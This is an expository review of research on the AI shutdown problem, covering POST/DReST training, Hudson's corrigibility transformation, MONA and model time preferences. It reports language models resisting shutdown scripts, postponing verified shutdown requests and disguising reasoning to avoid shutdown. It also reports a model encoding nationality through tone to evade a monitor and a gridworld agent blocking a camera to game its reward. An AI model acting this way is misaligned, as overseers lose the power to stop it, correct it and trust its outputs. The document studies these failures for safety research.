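In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the theorem about preventing or causing a press of the shutdown button leaves out what happens when people ask an agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to. A request can change an agent's beliefs, because it is evidence that carrying on might be disastrous. It can also change what is at stake, because tampering with the button after a request means defying someone. An agent that cares about people's wishes might therefore prefer to keep running in general and still accept shutdown when asked.

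Thornley considered training agents to dislike tampering with the shutdown button but doubted that developers could rely on it. An agent might learn not to block the button but still avoid shutdown by using misleading arguments, building a decoy button or creating copies that ignore the real one. Developers can't yet tell whether an agent has learned a general aversion to tampering or just a list of forbidden tricks. The aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large reward.

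Thorstad replies that an agent can fall short of what people want and still care enough about them not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. This is a fair objection to using the theorem as evidence that catastrophe is likely. It doesn't help the depot's operators, because their agent values only output. If asked to shut down, that agent learns that someone is about to switch it off, but the request gives it no reason to let them.

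### When learned goals favour staying on

Whether real agents resemble the depot agent depends on what they learn in training. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar studied this in 2023, building on the power theorems of Turner and colleagues. In their model, as Thorstad describes it, training reveals the right behaviour only in the states the agent visits. The agent could have learned any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in those states, and the model treats all these functions as equally likely.

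The agent then reaches a new state, where it can shut down or move on to other states it has never visited. At least one of those is *recurrent*, meaning that the agent can always return to it. For any reward function that makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and the recurrent state gives another reward function that is just as likely, because training gave no information about either state. Under the swapped function, the agent does better by staying on if γ is high enough.

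A small example shows why γ matters. Suppose the shutdown state yields 1 unit per step, and a distant resting place yields 0. To get to the resting place, the agent has to spend ten steps losing 1 unit each. It shuts down. After the swap, the resting place yields 1 unit per step and the shutdown state 0, so the value of going there is

$$\frac{\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma} = \frac{2\gamma^{10}-1}{1-\gamma}$$

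This is positive only if γ is above about 0.933. A less patient agent shuts down under both reward functions, because it values the journey less than shutting down.

With more recurrent states, there are more swaps that make the agent resist shutdown, so the probability that it accepts shutdown can fall arbitrarily low. But this assumes that all the reward functions are equally likely, which Thorstad rejects here much as he does for the power theorems. Agents apply what they learned in training to new situations, so one that has learned to comply with shutdown requests may continue to do so. The result therefore shows how patience can matter when training leaves the agent's goal undetermined, but not how often that happens.

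### Preferences only between lives of the same length

The theorems on preferences suggest another approach, giving up completeness. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). A trajectory is everything an agent experiences and does until shutdown, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Preference is defined here by behaviour, so an agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

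Such an agent might choose at random between a short life with 5 paperclips and a long one, whether the long one has 5 paperclips or 50. Yet it would always choose 50 paperclips over 5 in lives of equal length. Giving each life a single score can't describe these choices, because both long lives would need the same score as the short one, but the one with 50 paperclips would also need a higher score than the one with 5.

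Thornley argues that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Whether or not it resists shutdown, every length has some probability, so it is choosing between two gambles over the same set of lengths. An agent with no preference between lengths won't sacrifice anything to make a longer life more likely, just as someone who doesn't care which flavour of ice cream a wheel of fortune selects won't bribe the seller to change the odds. Thornley calls this *neutrality*. If one option is better than another at some lengths and worse at none, a neutral agent takes the better option, whatever the probabilities of those lengths. Its lack of preference between lengths therefore need not lead it to resist shutdown half the time.

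In his example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow or resist a shutdown:

| | Paperclips in a short life | Paperclips in a long life | Chance of a long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% |

Resisting shutdown yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing it yields 1.2, so an ordinary maximizer resists. A neutral agent allows the shutdown, because in either case it would end up with one fewer paperclip if it resisted. This works whenever resisting uses time or resources the agent could have spent on its goal, which Thornley expects in almost all situations.

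Neutrality alone doesn't determine the agent's choice when one option is better for a short life and another for a long one. Thornley shows that, under further assumptions, the agent compares options by adding up their utility at each length of life, using fixed weights that don't depend on the actual probabilities of those lengths. For example, suppose the agent can earn its user 1 dollar now, or invest and earn 3 dollars at the next step if it is still running. With equal weights, taking the dollar scores 1 for the short life plus 1 for the long one, while investing scores 0 plus 3, so the agent invests. It can therefore plan for the future without trying to extend its own life.

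### Training for random choice

To produce these preferences, the DReST method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. The agent can't observe or remember the lengths it chose before, so it can't alternate between them.

A simplified version shows why this leads to random choice. Suppose an agent chooses between a short and a long run, and its reward is the share of the available coins it collects. The trainer halves this reward whenever a run has the same length as the one before. An agent that collects every coin but always picks the long run earns 1/2 per run. If it picks the long run with probability $p$, it repeats the previous length with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. That probability is lowest at $p = 1/2$, where the agent earns 3/4 on average.

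Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested DReST on agents that use deep learning, in small grid worlds where pressing a button extends the run. As Thorstad reports, they measured neutrality by how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths $l$:

$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_{l} \Pr(l)\, \log_2 \Pr(l)$$

With two lengths, this is 1 if the agent picks each half the time, about 0.47 if it picks one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always picks the same one. Their other measure is

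$$\text{Usefulness} = \sum_{l} \Pr(l)\, \frac{C_l}{C_l^*}$$

where $C_l$ is the average number of coins the agent collects in runs of length $l$, and $C_l^*$ is the highest average possible in that time. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures. However, the usefulness measure doesn't penalize an agent for choosing a short run in which there are few coins to collect.

### A set end date or indifference to length

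In the depot, ending the objective after step 19 and training for POST both remove the motive to prevent the shutdown at step 20. Suppose cancelling the shutdown reduces the agent's total by 1 unit and would let it run for 100 steps. A POST-agent compares only runs of the same length. Cancelling would give it 19 units instead of 20 if it runs for 20 steps, and 99 instead of 100 if it runs for 100, so it does not cancel the shutdown.

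Setting an end date and using POST have different effects if the operators change their minds about when to stop the agent. An agent whose objective ends after step 19 would use resources to prevent a shutdown at step 15, but a POST-agent would not. POST therefore suits an agent that people may need to stop without warning. A set date requires people to know in advance how long they want the agent to run.

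A set date limits resource seeking more than POST does. A 20-step objective gives the agent no reason to expand the depot. A POST-agent compares expanding with not expanding separately for each run length. Both yield 20 if it runs for 20 steps, but expanding yields 180 rather than 100 if it runs for 100. Expanding is never worse and sometimes better, so the agent expands even if it is almost certain to be shut down by step 20. A designer could combine the methods by giving a POST-agent an objective that ignores everything after a set date.

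### What POST gives up

Thorstad compares a POST-agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because they would rather keep their money whether or not the authorities jail them. This person ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thorstad adds that an agent can lose a great deal by treating long and short runs alike. For example, suppose a short run yields at most 1 coin and a long one at most 100. An agent that chooses between them with equal probability averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100, even though both would have a perfect usefulness score.

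Thornley had already discussed the comparison with the tax dodger, who makes a mistake because they prefer to stay out of jail, whereas a POST-agent doesn't prefer a longer life. This answers the charge that the agent reasons badly, but the agent still loses the coins. In practice, the agent also wouldn't choose evenly, because it would be uncertain how long it will run. It wouldn't give up anything for more time, which could lose even more coins. People could avoid much of this loss by deciding how long the agent runs and giving it more time when they want more work.

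A worse problem is recklessness. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn 1 dollar honestly or steal 2, and it earns another 100 dollars if it is still running at the next step. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works honestly and a 1% chance if it steals. Honest work therefore has an expected total of 100 dollars, compared with 3 dollars for theft. The agent steals anyway, because theft earns it 1 dollar more whether or not it is shut down before the next step. Thornley replies that people can still shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. That makes POST better suited to mistakes people can notice and fix than to harm they can't undo.

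A POST-agent may still resist shutdown in some cases. For example, it might build a factory on top of the shutdown button simply because that is the most convenient place. Thornley recommends having several ways to switch the agent off.

It might also make commitments before it learns something important. In another of his examples, an agent earns 2 units in total if operators shut it down early. In longer runs, it earns 2 after bad news and 5 after good news. If it builds a robot that will prevent early shutdown only after good news, more of the longer runs follow good news, which raises their average from 2.5 to about 3.3. It therefore builds the robot if doing so takes nothing from its earnings. With equal weights on the two lengths, it doesn't build the robot if doing so takes more than about 0.42 units.

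Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that POST makes an agent treat a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed. For example, if the investing agent's chance of reaching the next step falls to 1%, it still gives up a certain dollar for an investment now worth 3 cents on average. Thornley notes that developers can choose how much weight each run length gets, so they could make the agent act as if long runs were unlikely. But they would have to set the weights in advance, and a shutdown command would not change them.

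### A one-step objective with a long view

Hudson's own proposal sets the discount factor to 0 but still lets the agent plan for the long run. It first lets the agent refuse a shutdown or any other change to its goal without penalty. For each action, the agent estimates the total reward it would eventually earn under its original goal if it took that action and used this option to refuse. The agent's new reward for the action is this estimate, plus a small bonus if it accepts changes. It receives this reward as soon as it chooses the action, so it gains nothing by continuing to run.

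Suppose the depot agent's original goal has γ = 0.99, and it can either run the depot normally or give up 5 units of reward to block the shutdown. If it could refuse the shutdown without losing any reward, running normally would be worth 100 units and blocking 95. Those estimates become its new rewards. Accepting the shutdown adds the bonus, so the agent does best by running the depot normally and accepting the shutdown.

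This amounts to a finite objective with a one-step horizon and a terminal value that covers an infinite future. The short horizon removes the motive to resist shutdown, but the terminal value preserves the motive to gather resources. If the agent can expand the depot, the estimated value of expanding is about 181 units, so it expands.

Hudson proves that the new goal leads to the same actions as the original, apart from accepting changes. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't value its own survival for its own sake, and that an action's effects on the rest of the world don't depend on which goal the agent has. Like POST, the method discourages blocking a shutdown only if blocking has at least a small downside for the agent. It also depends on the agent's estimates of what would happen if it refused. In grid worlds, agents trained this way accepted shutdown in cases where agents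 with standard training didn't. Describing the goal in language models' prompts also greatly reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to avoid detection and shutdown.

### Resistance on short tasks

The best-known shutdown experiment used a task with an obvious end. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, a message warned each model that using the command again would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

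When models were instructed to allow the shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction explicitly covered shutdowns that interrupted the task, and 2% when the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority over all others.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested three leading models in a 2025 follow-up. Resistance disappeared when they strengthened the instruction and explained that complying meant continuing to request problems until the script ran. It also disappeared when they explained that the shutdown would wipe the model and replace it with a more capable system.

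A finite objective can explain why a model would resist shutdown. If a model cares only about finishing ten problems, a shutdown after the fifth stops it from reaching its goal, even if it gives no weight to anything after the tenth. These results therefore don't show that the models wanted to survive for a long time. The follow-up is evidence against a desire to survive, since a model with that desire would have more reason to resist if it expected to be wiped.

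But the horizon can't explain why different instructions produced such different rates. The task was equally long in every version, so the differences must have come from how the models interpreted the instructions or how much weight they gave them.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested newer models in more varied settings. They inserted shutdown requests into records of programming work and noted whether the model stopped, refused, postponed the shutdown or carried on. Seven models faced 63,000 such tests, in which they could check a request's digital signature. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and in 1.4% on recorded conversations with real developers. In smaller runs, the models had no way to check who sent the request. The table shows how often they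 failed to comply on Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | Could check the request | Could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |

Ignoring an unverified shutdown request can be sensible. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 stopped in one, and Qwen stopped in none.

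Some of the disobedience does look like attachment to a task. In one test, Kimi confirmed that a request was genuine but postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its finished fix. In the developer conversations, about 61% of the responses that failed to comply came after the model had verified the request. Models complied most often after reading that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use their changes. At that point, an agent that cares only about the task has no reason to resist shutdown, but one that wants to keep running still does. However, the models' stated reasons may not be their real ones, and in the developer conversations a plain order from a human overseer worked almost as well as saying the task was cancelled.

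The timing of disobedience fits a finite objective less well. An agent that discounts later rewards and earns its whole reward on completion has more reason to resist shutdown near the end. On SWE-bench Verified, the rate of disobedience rose as expected, from 0.3% early in the work to 1.2% late. But on Terminal-Bench 2 it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and then fell to 1.9%, partly because models became less likely to dismiss the request as suspicious.

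These tests all gave the models a goal in their instructions. The results can't rule out longer-lasting goals acquired in training, especially if a model recognizes a test and behaves differently. Biyani and colleagues also didn't test whether a model would persuade its operator never to send the shutdown request, which an agent with a distant horizon might find easier than refusing. Asking models to shut down after they have submitted their finished work would help separate the explanations, because an objective that ends with the task would then give them no reason to stay on.

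## What training on short episodes does to an agent's goals

Developers of language models can't write the model's objective down as a formula, as the depot agent's designer could. They choose a reward, and training adjusts the model until its behaviour earns more of that reward. If the reward covers only an hour of work, training shapes what the model does in that hour, but the model's goals may still extend beyond it.

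### One training score, several possible goals

Suppose a developer trains the depot agent in episodes of 15 steps, and the depot returns to its starting state after each episode. Expanding the depot takes ten steps and leaves five steps that earn 2 units each, for a total of 10 units. Running the depot normally earns 15 units.

An agent that cares about only 15 steps will run the depot normally. So will an agent that wants as much output as possible forever, if it knows that the reset would wipe out any expansion. Both earn 15 units in every episode, so training does not favour one over the other. Once the developer puts them in charge of a real depot that keeps running, the agent with the 15-step goal leaves the depot as it is, and the agent with the endless goal expands it.

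Training works against a long-term goal when pursuing it lowers the agent's reward within the episode. If the agent with the endless goal didn't know about the reset, it would expand, score 10 and be less likely to expand next time. But an agent that understands its situation may expect low scores to change its goals. It then has a reason to earn the full reward during training, so that it can pursue the same goals afterward.

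There are some reasons to expect long-term goals to arise. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of aims without an end date. "Keep the depot productive" also seems a simpler goal than the same aim with a cut-off at step 15, which requires the agent to keep track of time. Models also have the concepts they would need. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, examined the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and found that it arranges time horizons in order from seconds to centuries. This shows that the model can represent a distant future, but does not show that it has goals for that future.

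Planning for the distant future takes effort but gets no reward within the episode, so training should tend to remove it if it interferes with the task. A model may also have no settled goal, short-term or long-term. It may instead have learned habits, such as checking the stock before setting prices, that it would carry into longer jobs without aiming for any particular outcome.

### Training on one step at a time

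A developer can shorten the training horizon much further, to a single step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose this in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*. In this kind of reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward through a strategy that its developer would not want and that takes more than one step to carry out.

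In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action $a$ in state $s_i$ that maximizes

$$r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_j\right]$$

Training scores each action by the sum of the later rewards in the episode, so it reinforces an early step that leads to a later reward, whether or not anyone understands how the step works.

*Myopic training* drops the sum and maximizes only $r(s_i,a)$, which is the same as setting γ to 0. An agent trained only this way would manage the depot poorly. It would never expand, however long the episode, because the first step of an expansion earns nothing.

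MONA therefore adds a second reward for the same step:

$$r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this judgment without waiting to see the action's results. Hudson's corrigible agent also combines a one-step objective with consideration of later effects, but it estimates those effects itself, whereas MONA uses the overseer's estimate.

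Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent gains nothing from controlling later states or rewards when it chooses an action. It can still gain from influencing the approval, for instance by persuading a human rater that a bad action is good.

### Three tests of MONA

Two of the experiments trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. The ordinary and myopic versions received the same rewards, but only ordinary training let the reward for the second step reinforce the first.

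In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed, and counted ten times as much as the score for the tests. A model can cheat by writing tests that are correct but too easy. For example, if the problem is to recognize triangles with two equal sides, the model could write tests that use only such triangles, and then write a program that always answers "true".

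Ordinary training produced tests of this kind over ten training runs per method. Its models earned a higher training score than MONA's but did worse on a separate set of 10 to 20 reliable tests per problem. The MONA models tried the same tricks during training but did not learn to rely on them.

The loan task tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

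Over five runs, the models with ordinary training scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The models had learned to convey nationality through tone. One rewrite described a Welsh teacher's debts as very low compared with her income, while the rewrite of the same application from an English teacher described her as having very little money to spare. Changing the nationality on an application while keeping the correct answer fixed greatly reduced these models' scores. It didn't affect the scores of the MONA models, which were about as high as possible without using nationality.

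In the third task, an agent in a small grid world had to push one of two boxes into a hole. It received a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 for each step, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. The agent could push in both boxes if it first used one to block the camera. Without discounting, this increases the total reward as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. When the training horizon was one step and the approval was accurate, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. When the horizon was long enough, it blocked the camera. When the approval contained errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all, but even with large errors, some horizons produced good performance without cheating.

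A fourth experiment was inconclusive because ordinary training did not produce lasting collusion for MONA to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected them to learn to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes signalling their limits through an opening bid of 0.0001 or 0.01, but went back to competing.

In one run of the loan experiment, the monitor's score was accidentally reversed, so the model got more reward for mentioning nationality. The model with ordinary training still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality, so it seldom tried. A long-term goal could survive later training in the same way if the model rarely did anything that training could correct, although a habit of wording is much simpler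 than a goal.

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive from training but does not guarantee what the trained model will do. A model that developers have given a lasting character may still pursue schemes that MONA never rewarded. The same is true of DReST, which also works by changing the training reward. A myopic agent can also take the first step of a scheme because that step happens to bring an immediate reward. Looking further ahead does not always raise the total reward. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead gets 91, the highest possible total, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

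### How much planning returns through approval

In principle, a one-step agent trained with MONA can act exactly as a perfect long-term planner would. This happens if the overseer's approval always equals the most reward the agent can expect from the next state onwards, because MONA then follows the same rule as backward induction. If the approval instead reflects the reward an expert would get from the next state onwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

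An overseer who values the depot's output with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 would therefore approve of the expansion, and the myopic agent would expand. MONA limits resource seeking only as far as the overseer disapproves of it. The agent also has no reason to block the off switch unless blocking it earns approval. An overseer who wants the switch to work will not approve, but one who judges actions only by their predicted output might.

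It therefore matters how the overseer decides what to approve. The safest method is to ask whether an action would help the overseer finish the task personally, but this rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. In the experiments, the overseer instead judged how useful an action seemed if the agent went on working. A developer could also consult a prediction market, but traders who noticed the hidden nationality in a loan summary might forecast a high score without reporting the trick. At the other extreme, an overseer could let the agent finish and then approve each step based on the reward it earned, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

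Farquhar and colleagues tested something close to this in the loan task. They had a separate model that was no longer learning make the loan decision, and they used its result as approval for the summary. The agent learned to convey nationality to that model through tone, so the cheating came back even though training was still myopic.

Because the overseer's approval doesn't depend on outcomes, an agent trained with MONA may not learn good actions whose value the overseer doesn't foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They meant it for agents whose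 plans people can no longer check.

MONA's effectiveness also depends on the size of a step. It can't prevent a harmful action that takes only one step, such as writing code that hard-codes the expected answers to the tests.

### What discounting does in language-model training

Developers of language models use discount factors mostly to control how long a model takes to finish. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method for training agents, which doesn't use discounting. The model makes several attempts at the same task, each attempt earns one reward at the end, and every step in an attempt receives the same credit.

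If every episode has the same length $H$ and the only reward is 1 for success at the end, adding a discount makes no difference to which policy is best. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove this by noting that the discounted score is

$$\gamma^H \Pr(\text{success})$$

At γ = 0.99 and $H$ = 100, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.33 and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.29. The discount shrinks both scores by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

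The result changes if an episode can end early. A success at step $T$ then scores $\gamma^T$, so earlier success scores higher, and a quick policy can outscore a more reliable one. Adalat and colleagues show how to keep this effect small. In episodes of at most 100 steps, for example, a γ of at least 0.9995 keeps the discounted score within 0.05 of the true probability of success.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use this preference for speed to shorten the reasoning that models write before they answer. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct answer and $L$ the average length of the correct ones, in tokens. For γ close to 1, the score is approximately

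$$p\,\big(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big)$$

As γ approaches 1, length matters only when choosing between equally accurate policies. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers on average.

If the discount factor γ is too low, training favors shorter reasoning even when it is less accurate. Suppose one way of reasoning takes 1,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time, and another takes 200 tokens and is right 80% of the time. The longer one scores higher only if γ is above about 0.99985. In experiments on school and competition mathematics, Ayoub and colleagues shortened answers substantially while keeping the accuracy of undiscounted training. They discounted only the reasoning tokens, and gave the discounted models more attempts during training to make up for their shorter answers.

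Ma and colleagues found that discounting did real damage on longer tasks. Their agents carried out requests across simulated phone apps, such as moving a wake-up alarm earlier and turning off the others. After each turn, the trainer reran the checks that decide whether the task is complete and rewarded the agent for any progress. With a discount of 0.95 per turn, the reward for final success gives the opening turn a credit of 0.63 in a 10-turn run but only 0.14 in a 40-turn run. Removing the discount raised the share of tasks completed at all three model sizes:

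| Model size (parameters) | γ = 0.95 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% |

For the smallest model, the discounted runs were 9% shorter than the standard runs, and for the mid-sized model they were 20% shorter. Most of the lost successes were on medium and hard tasks, which need more turns.

These discount factors apply to tokens or turns within one task, so they don't measure how much the model values next year's money. A model that learned to answer in fewer tokens could still advise its user to plant oaks that take decades to mature.

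### Measuring how patient models are

The training setup doesn't show how patient a model is, so researchers have tried to measure patience from the model's choices. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve models a list of eight choices between a payment soon and a payment in four weeks, for example 19 cents now or 20 cents later. Each model named the question at which it would first switch to the later payment. The answers imply discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95, which are the lowest and highest values the list can detect.

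They then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, adjusted by close to the maximum of 0.33. GPT-4o sometimes became less patient when told to think of the future. Some other models gave the same answer whatever the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B gave widely varying answers to identical questions. The two reasoning models also chose later payments when told to act as a finance minister and earlier ones when told they were living through a disaster. Their patience seems to depend largely on the role they are playing.

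Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested models with a simulated job search in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve. The model plays an unemployed worker who receives a benefit and one job offer each day. It can take the offered wage permanently or wait for a better one, and the worker has a small chance of dying each day. The lowest wage the model accepts shows how much it values later income.

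A simplified case shows how. Suppose the benefit is 50 a day, offers are 100 or 200 with equal probability, and the worker never dies. Write β for the discount factor per day. Accepting 100 is worth $100/(1-\beta)$. Holding out for 200 has a value $U$ that satisfies

$$U = 50 + \beta\left(\tfrac12\cdot\frac{200}{1-\beta} + \tfrac12\,U\right)$$

The two are equal at β = 0.5, so a worker who accepts 100 has a β of at most 0.5 and one who waits has a β of at least 0.5.

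The open-weight models in the study, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, had average discount factors between about 0.2 and 0.8. Even at 0.8 a day, income a week away counts for about a fifth of its value. For most combinations of model and prompt, the estimates varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 as wages and benefits changed. Larger models usually had a clear lowest acceptable wage, but the smallest models often accepted offers below the benefit, which no discount factor can explain.

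Cook and colleagues presented the same mathematical problem as a job search and as the sale of a financial asset. The estimated discount factor was 0.46 higher in the job search for Mistral Small 3.1 and 0.52 lower for OLMo 2. Giving the models different personas had little effect. Many models recognized the job search as a textbook problem, so their answers may partly reflect text about it in their training data. The prompt also told them to maximize lifetime income, so the risk of death was the only reason to discount future income. A low estimate may therefore reflect poor calculation rather than impatience.

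Rios-Sialer and colleagues got the opposite result from a standard questionnaire about choosing between money now and money later. If a payment $t$ days away is given the hyperbolic weight $1/(1+kt)$, people have a $k$ of about 0.013, while the models' values were below 0.005. A payment 100 days away then keeps 43% of its value for a person and at least 67% for a model. Writing out its reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. *Patient* and *impatient* thus seem to describe a model's answers to one kind of question more than a lasting trait. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) adds that most models' choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones don't fit ordinary discounting.

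Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models respect a finite horizon set in the prompt. Models chose between 20,000 dollars in six months and at least 100,000 dollars in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller payment would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B picked the late payment 47% to 53% of the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases. Even among these, the smaller Claude models relied on a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. A weaker model may therefore not act on a deadline stated in its prompt.

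Changing a model's internal activity may give developers more direct control. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the activity in some of Qwen3-4B's middle layers, which raised the relative odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. Reversing the pattern made short-term answers more likely, and stronger changes made the writing worse. Cook and colleagues used a similar method to adjust Phi 4 over a wide range, but it had no effect on Gemma 3.

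### Why choices may not reveal the horizon

Even consistent choices can leave an agent's patience unclear. Suppose an agent turns down the depot's ten-step expansion. It might have γ = 0.9 and get twice the reward from doubled output, or it might have γ = 0.99 and get only 5% more reward. If the expansion took five steps, the impatient agent would accept and the patient one would still refuse, so someone who judged patience by willingness to invest would rank the two in the wrong order.

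*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) considers an observer who knows how an agent discounts and sees everything it would do in an environment with episodes of limited length. The paper proves that many reward functions fit this behaviour equally well. In nearly every such environment, some of them lead to different behaviour under another discount function, as long as the two discount functions treat the first step of delay differently. A developer who learned an agent's rewards by watching it therefore couldn't reliably predict what it would do if it became more patient.

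An agent's goals are even harder to infer from its behavior when its preferences are inconsistent over time. In an example from Skalse and Abate, buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefit one step later is 30. With hyperbolic weights $1/(1+t)$, the whole plan is worth 1 at the start, but after the purchase the rest of the plan is worth −1. Three agents with these same rewards and this same discount function can behave differently. An agent that sticks to its plan buys the membership and exercises. One that doesn't foresee its change of mind buys the membership but doesn't exercise, and one that does foresee it never buys.

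Watching an agent in several environments can narrow down its possible goals, as the five-step expansion does. But no test that ends after 15 steps can distinguish the depot agent that cares about 15 steps from the one that cares about all steps, if both know that nothing survives the reset. To distinguish them, a test has to let the agent's actions have effects after the episode ends, and the agent has to believe that they will.

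## Long projects run as a series of time-limited tasks

Developers can't yet reliably set a trained model's horizon, but they can choose how much work to give it at once. The depot's owners may want the business to do well for thirty years, but they don't have to give the agent that goal. They could instead give it a budget and a week's work, then decide at the end of each week whether to assign another week and what it should be for.

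### A written limit on each task

OpenAI includes a version of this arrangement in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added the principle in September 2025, comparing the agent to a consultant who works under an agreed scope of work. The October 2025 version requires the agent and the user to share an understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop and ask (OpenAI, 2025). The suggested record of this scope has fields for a latest time and a maximum cost. Every scope must also include a shutdown timer, after which the agent does nothing more until someone confirms a new scope.

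In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants an agent to book a business trip to London for 15 to 18 March, and the agent offers to finish all the reservations within 24 hours. Those 24 hours limit when the agent may act, but its objective has to extend beyond them, because the user needs a room near their meetings in March. An agent that gave no weight to anything after the first day would have no reason to avoid a hotel that was about to close. A task with a deadline therefore still needs something like a terminal value, which here could be the user's opinion of the itinerary.

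OpenAI also forbids its models to treat self-preservation, shutdown evasion or the accumulation of computing power, data or credentials as goals. Models may consider these things only strictly as a means to following instructions. That exception covers the usual reason for seeking resources. The depot agent, for example, expands only to increase the output its owners asked for. The rule on scope is stricter and prohibits acquiring resources or starting sub-agents unless the instructions explicitly authorize it.

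People keep the largest aims. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously. It also calls the Model Spec a target that the company's current models do not fully meet.

OpenAI's notes on its updates of October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 list no change to the scope principle. OpenAI made a larger revision on 29 October 2026, which its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as a reorganization around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. He welcomes a new section that requires models to actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, but regrets that users can now override the rule on controlling side effects, which nobody could override before.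 That rule matters a good deal on long projects, because side effects can persist after a task's time limit has passed.

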